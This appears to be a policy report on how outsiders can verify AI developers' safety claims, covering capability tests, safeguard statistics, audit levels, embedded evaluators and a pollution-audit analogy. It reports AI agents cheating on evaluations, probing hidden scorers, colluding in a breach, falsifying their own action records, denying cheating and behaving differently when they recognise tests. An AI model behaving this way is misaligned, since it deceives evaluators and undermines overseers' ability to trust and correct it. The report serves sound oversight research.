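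A foreign government could conclude from the trial that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks, even with the models' safety classifiers off. A very large effect on a typical task also looks unlikely. The trial gives no direct evidence about Anthropic's claim, a year later, that Mythos 5 falls short of helping with novel weapons. That claim concerns a newer model and a different kind of harm. Specialists who might attempt to make such weapons would know better than a novice what to ask and when to doubt the answer. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

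### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures how well AI models do long software tasks. It times people on a large set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds on 50% of attempts. This "50% time horizon" is based on how long a person would take, and a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in far less time.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark them. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the time horizon in three ways:

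| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these three ways to count cheating attempts is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

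If a law or treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol was over the limit. A foreign government should therefore not rely on any of the time-horizon figures. It could conclude with more confidence that the model tends to exploit weaknesses in its surroundings to get a good score, which is useful to know about a system that might reach the government's computers.

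METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A government that accepts METR's judgment is therefore relying partly on OpenAI's own figures.

Cheating has affected more than one model and more than one tester. All five leading models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most would not admit it when asked. METR updated its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,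 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Cheating is probably harder when people mark the work, but human marking is slower and other testers may disagree with it.

### How many attempts does a safeguard test need?

Testers check a safeguard by trying to make it fail, and a good safeguard rarely fails. If they try 300 times to get a model to do something forbidden and never succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 attempts without a failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so a much higher rate would be unlikely to produce this result. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

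Suppose the safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts on average and each attempt is independent. The chance that it passes the 300-attempt test is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or 74%. Once the model is in use, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. So a safeguard can pass the test and then fail in use even if nobody cheated or made a mistake.

| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that a safeguard failing once in 1,000 passes |
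| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Astra's true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% if there were 50 cases, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol would be clear either way, but an affected state may care more about whether the remaining rate is 6% or 0.3%.

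Real attackers also pose a greater risk than this arithmetic suggests, because their attempts are not independent. They learn from refusals, and they can repeat and share a trick that works. Testers may make 300 attempts that are minor variations on three ideas, and so learn much less than they would from 300 different ones. A good safeguard test therefore needs skilled people trying to break the safeguard, as well as a large number of automated attempts.

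Testing safeguards also requires long conversations with the model. In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then provide the information after the user gradually changes the context.

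Safeguards differ so much between models that a government can't assume one developer's test results apply to another's models. The security company Gray Swan tested how often hostile instructions placed in a prompt changed a model's behaviour. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

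### The model tested and the system in use

AISI disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Testers normally do this when measuring capability, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. From the result, a government can roughly estimate what someone could do with stolen weights, or with a jailbreak that removed every restriction. To learn what an ordinary customer can do, the government needs a separate test of the safeguards on the system that customers use, including any filters and monitoring around the model.

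A government that sees only the capability test or only the safeguard test can badly misjudge a model's risk. A model with alarming capabilities may have safeguards that hold up well, and a high refusal rate matters little if the model has no dangerous abilities.

Another difficulty is that test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had the same name, but only the newer one could complete Cooling Tower. Safeguards can also get worse between versions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for two newer models, in which OpenAI reports that it found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted what the models refuse. A government that had carefully tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would have needed to test them again. It would also need proof that the version it tested was the one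 in use.

Sometimes outsiders cannot get the new version of a model, as happened to Britain's AISI with Mythos 5.1 in September. The country's AI minister later said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government and developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements, so it may have to judge a future model from tests of an older one.

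Test conditions can also differ from real use. During an AISI cyber test earlier in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The precaution is clearly right, but an attacker would have internet access and might get more out of the same model.

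If people can download a model's weights, a government learns very little from testing its safeguards, because users can remove them. The government should instead test what the model can do with its refusals removed and with extra training for the harmful task. AISI expects that in 2027 open-weight models may match the cyber abilities shown in Zero Energy, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If so, today's results with safeguards off show other countries what anyone with suitable hardware may soon be able to run.

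### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but it may not, because models can often tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might not think about it unprompted, or might notice and behave no differently.

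There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals connected with recognising a test changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

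A favourable result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, and adding more attempts may not help much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 attempts would be about one in five million. If it recognised 90% of them, it would misbehave in only 0.5% of attempts overall, and that chance would rise to 22%. Using the usual calculation, testers would then conclude that the failure rate was at most about 1%, although it was 5% in real use.

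When a model recognises that it is being tested, an unfavourable result is usually more informative than a favourable one, because it at least shows that the model can misbehave. There are exceptions. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a capability test, recognition can lower or raise the score, because the model may deliberately underperform or use information about the test to cheat.

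*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The refusal was probably more useful to a foreign government than a pass would have been. The problem may be getting worse, at least at OpenAI, whose system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

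Testers can make their tests look more like real work and compare the results with records of what the model did in actual use. They can also alter the model's internal signals, as in the experiments above, to see whether it still behaves well when it no longer seems to recognise the test. But for a closed model, outside testers need the developer's cooperation to use either the records or the internals.

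## How much access does a verifier need, and how much confidence does it buy?

The access a verifier needs depends on the claim. Anyone with a paid account can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but they can't tell whether the developer paused a training run in August or has a more dangerous model for internal use only.

Researchers describe access to a model as black-box, gray-box or white-box. With black-box access, the verifier sends requests and sees only the answers. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the model's internal activity. Gray-box access lies in between, and might include the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs. These terms cover only the model, but Brundage and colleagues also list ways to examine the organisation around it, such as reviewing computing records and board minutes or talking casually with staff.

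| Access | What a verifier can test with it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the model as customers get it | Safeguard claims, such as refusal rates | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Querying it with filters and refusals off | Capability claims, including claims that a model cannot do something | Abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model may be hiding an ability or recognising tests | Other models the developer has |
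| Training and computing records | Procedure claims, such as a pause in training; signs of undisclosed models | Work missing from the records |
| Logs of what models did | Incident claims, and how often safeguards fail in real use | Anything that nobody logged or that someone altered |
| Security systems | Security claims, through attempted break-ins | Weaknesses the testers miss |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer followed its procedures on paper | Whether people did what the documents describe |
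| Staff | How people make decisions in practice, and where to look next | What staff forget or prefer not to mention |

A verifier can assess one part of a company accurately and draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor who had spent July 2026 testing OpenAI's public products could have correctly reported that their safeguards worked, but would have missed the internal model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly.

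### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level doesn't mean the findings are favorable, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates below are theirs, and they call them highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust |
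| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests several versions of one system, with filters on and off; reads some internal documents; interviews key staff | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests; examines samples of logs and decision records; interviews staff in several departments; confirms that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
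| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to all models; may examine any system or decision; monitors training and computing use continuously | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds hardware inspections, unannounced visits and several independent audit teams | That nobody is using a completely new evasion technique, and well-studied cryptography holds |

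AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all leading AI systems because auditors can already perform it and have run early pilots. Some other professions would not consider such a brief engagement an audit, but it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. It can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents.

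Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. It is the lowest level at which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor can catch a company that does sloppy safety work or publishes only its favourable test results. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but hoped AAL-3 would be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

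This is a problem for an affected state because auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to uncover deliberate deception. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. A state that trusts neither the developer nor the developer's home government therefore needs a level of assurance that nobody can yet provide. An ally that worries mainly about carelessness could get much of what it needs from AAL-2.

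### One safeguard claim at each level

OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests is a useful example of what each level would add.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would spend a few weeks trying its own jailbreaks on Astra, with OpenAI's filters on and then off. A refusal rate of 60% would cast serious doubt on the claim. A rate near 91% would support it, at least for the jailbreaks the auditor tried. But the auditor would have to take OpenAI's word that customers get the same version of the model.

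At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of OpenAI's own test requests and check the scoring. The auditor might find from internal records that OpenAI ran several such tests and published the best result. The auditor could confirm that the audited and public models are the same by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. Interviews with the people who handle alerts from OpenAI's monitoring would help test the company's broader claim that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The auditor could still miss a version with weaker safeguards that OpenAI had supplied to a single customer.

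An AAL-3 auditor could examine every version. Automated monitoring would also show if OpenAI loosened a filter after the audit, and the certificate would then be invalid until someone reviewed the change. AAL-4 would guard against OpenAI secretly running a copy of Astra with no safeguards.

Even then, somebody might invent a jailbreak that Astra could not withstand. Brundage and colleagues accept that at AAL-3 an auditor could still miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about. Deeper access helps with rare failures, because logs of real use can contain far more attempts than any tester could make. But a state mostly gains confidence from the higher levels that the developer is telling the truth about what it knows.

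### What developers offer now

Developers describe a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practice among the forum's members, a group of leading AI companies. Outside assessors may confirm a developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the methods and reasoning. They may also apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In that last role, they help with the company's assessment more than they check it. When a developer announces that outside experts tested a model, a foreign government should ask which of these jobs they did.

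Rerunning a test can expose scoring errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result. Reviewing only the method would miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test, though it might show that a supposed test of bioweapons skill measures only general knowledge of microbiology. A rerun may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult. Assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible when time is limited, provided the developer does not decide alone which results those are.

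These methods overlap with AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2 but differ in who controls the work. In the forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what the developers expect to be most informative. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose the measures and widen the scope if problems appear. They also want audits to cover the whole company, whereas the forum's account leaves out broader auditing. That account dates from August 2025, so the forum's members may have changed their practice since.

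### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that outside reviewers check whether developers follow these policies. Other reviews would judge whether the policies are strict enough, so a developer could pass a compliance review by following a weak policy.

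"Third-party compliance review" can mean very different amounts of work. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads material such as published policies and organisation charts, and the AI company announces only that a review took place. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also study internal reports, interview staff, and examine monitoring systems and code. They repeat the review every year, and the AI company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

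Interviews can reveal a lot, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially from a launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These would help, although reviewers would still need evidence to support an anonymous tip.

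A reviewer who has every document and candid answers from staff still cannot check a promise so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it. A December 2025 rating of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues found widespread vague wording. They also compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind's earlier version included a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A reviewer could have looked for a doubling under the earlier version, but under the later one, two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

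In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, xAI wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. If xAI now turned away every outside tester, a compliance reviewer would find no breach of that clause. Stelling and colleagues stress that they judged published documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its wording.

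Few companies promise a compliance review. In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues rated, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic commits to roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. OpenAI promises outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole.

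Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional clauses with "if-then" commitments, which state what will trigger an action. They also suggest that reviewers list the promises that are too vague to check. Such a list would show a foreign government which promises not to rely on, even if the review found no breach.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

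The team read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete these were, the team took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. This check is a good way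 to catch careless omissions, but it would work less well against deliberate concealment because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have had no contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how their test's automated scorer worked.

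These findings help with the three claims that OpenAI made about the incident:

- OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model. METR's evidence supports this, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on that model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI said Astra had no part in it. METR found nothing to contradict this, but could not rule out that other models accounted for a small share of the activity.
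- OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. METR did not assess this claim, though it thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI set the period for investigation as 26 June to 13 July. That is longer than the week Fortune reported, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security damage went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

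Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to analyse it. METR caught the model making errors and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

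OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The investigation does not exactly match any of Brundage and colleagues' levels. The logs and staff interviews resemble AAL-2, but six days is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit. METR also had to take OpenAI's word that it was missing no critical steps from the days between 26 June and 6 July.

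For Australia, the narrow scope was a bigger problem than the short visit. The Medicare breach happened about a week before the agreed period began. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, three days before METR's last visit began, but the agreed questions did not cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. An Australian official who trusted everything in METR's report would still have had no reason to check the Medicare portal.

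According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has called for broader investigations, in which outsiders would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address those causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after sufficiently severe incidents, with access like that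 of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Voluntary access let METR in while OpenAI was still investigating, which a legal process might not have done. But OpenAI could also decide which weeks METR examined, which a legal power of investigation could prevent.

### Security, trade secrets and delay

Developers have reason to limit access, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its models also learns where an attacker might get in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study by Benaroch that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They still think the security benefits of reviews may outweigh the risks, because reviewers also find weaknesses and because banks and cloud companies routinely admit outside reviewers. The 247 incidents alone don't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because we would also need to know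 how many outsiders had access without causing harm and how many breaches reviewers prevented.

The Frontier Model Forum says that perfect replication may be infeasible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or depend on systems that a company cannot securely share. But a verifier can often see trade secrets without publishing them. For example, METR's team read the models' full reasoning at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then limited the public report to thirty direct excerpts. Technical methods can also reduce how much a verifier has to see.

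Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest developers. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, and OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own logs. The same audit could be too expensive for a small company. Staff time is harder to spare, especially during an incident, when the people who can answer an investigator's questions are also trying to fix the problem.

Delay can also hurt people outside the company, including defenders abroad who are waiting for a new model. Brundage and colleagues would limit the delay by reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, so that auditors check only what has changed at each release. This would save less time when a new model is much more capable, because the auditor would have to test its new abilities from scratch.

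The security objection to giving verifiers access is strongest for model weights, which a thief would most want. A verifier can check most claims about safeguards, procedures and past incidents without the weights, so developers have a weaker case for withholding logs, decision records and access to staff. Access to weights and internal activity becomes important when a model may be hiding an ability or behaving well only because it detects a test. Even then, the verifier can study the model on the developer's computers.

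If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do. An affected state could do the same, but it should first find out whether the developer chose to refuse or did so because its home government told it to.

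## What keeps a verifier independent of the developer?

A verifier is independent of a developer if it can publish an unfavourable report without losing anything it needs. It may need the developer's fees or future access to its models, and its staff may hope to work for the developer. The developer may also be able to keep the report from the public.

The most familiar threat to a verifier's independence is being paid by the developer it checks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that the same could happen with AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire a firm known for leniency, without bribing anyone, and other firms will notice that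 lenient reports win work.

Verifiers who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new audit laws, says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR was unpaid for its Hugging Face report, but a similar worry influenced some of its drafting.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

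An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat offers good evidence about how to reduce these pressures. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme they studied, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who took readings on three visits a year and sent the report to the plant and the regulator.

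The scheme already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

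The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
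- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants, without telling their auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, for 73% of plants. The rechecks found such readings at only 19%.

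Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings as compliant than the rechecks did. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests the improvement came from better incentives and not just better auditors.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

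The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no rechecks, and an honest auditor could not afford to do the work if the fee were too low.

### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The old system's failure is still a useful warning for AI. The system had certification, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports, but these did little while plants could choose and pay their auditors and nobody checked the readings.

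Paying verifiers from a common pool should carry over fairly well. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to fund one, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The pool would need fixed contributions, or developers could punish an unwelcome report by giving less the following year.

Random assignment would help less with AI developers than in Gujarat because there are so few qualified verifiers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of leading AI models. The same names keep appearing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent testers, and it chose METR and Apollo Research again in November 2026. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If only three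 or four organisations can do a job, a randomly chosen verifier will probably soon be assigned to the same developer again.

The small number of developers is a bigger problem. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant as a client had hundreds of other possible ones, but a verifier shut out by both OpenAI and Anthropic would lose access to many of the most capable models.

Random rechecks are also a weaker deterrent in a small market. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. But there are so few audits of AI developers that it should be possible to recheck all of them.

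Rechecks of AI evaluations would need a different method, however. Gujarat's auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results, as METR did when it scored one model's cheating in three ways. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could penalise an evaluator who found a new problem. It would be better for the second team to examine the first team's transcripts and rerun its tests.

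Gujarat's inspectors also did not need the plants' goodwill to get in, whereas an AI verifier usually needs the developer's. Changing who pays the verifier would not solve that problem unless a law or binding contract also guaranteed access.

### Pledges to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He called for AI companies to give such teams "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026).

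Embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices, could notice problems that an occasional visitor would miss, but they would also depend on the developer for their desks, computers and many of their daily contacts.

The pledges did not settle who would pay. METR can afford to refuse developers' money, as it did for the Hugging Face review, because it has other funders. CNBC reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR therefore depends on its donors rather than on developers' fees, so a foreign government should also ask who those donors are.

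Anthropic's first embedded team comes from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but Anthropic still both selects and pays the people checking its safeguards, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to pay for their own pilots.

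### The October dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also relies on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in the Financial Express, reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described publicly. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

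The researchers called the official reasons a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

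Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because neither side has published the messages at issue. OpenAI may well have had good reason to act, since a company needs to protect confidential information, but it has chosen not to give details and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage employees from talking to verifiers. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A written rule on what staff may tell a verifier would protect the company's secrets and the employees who follow the rule.

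### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are waiting periods meant to limit conflicts when people change jobs. The assessors have different tasks and terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
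| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which employees they may talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
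| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing resources and workspace and must approve each member of the team. The team can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. In return, Transluce may tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

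Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits on its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These rights matter to a foreign government because a report that lists the refusals helps it judge how much to rely on the conclusions.

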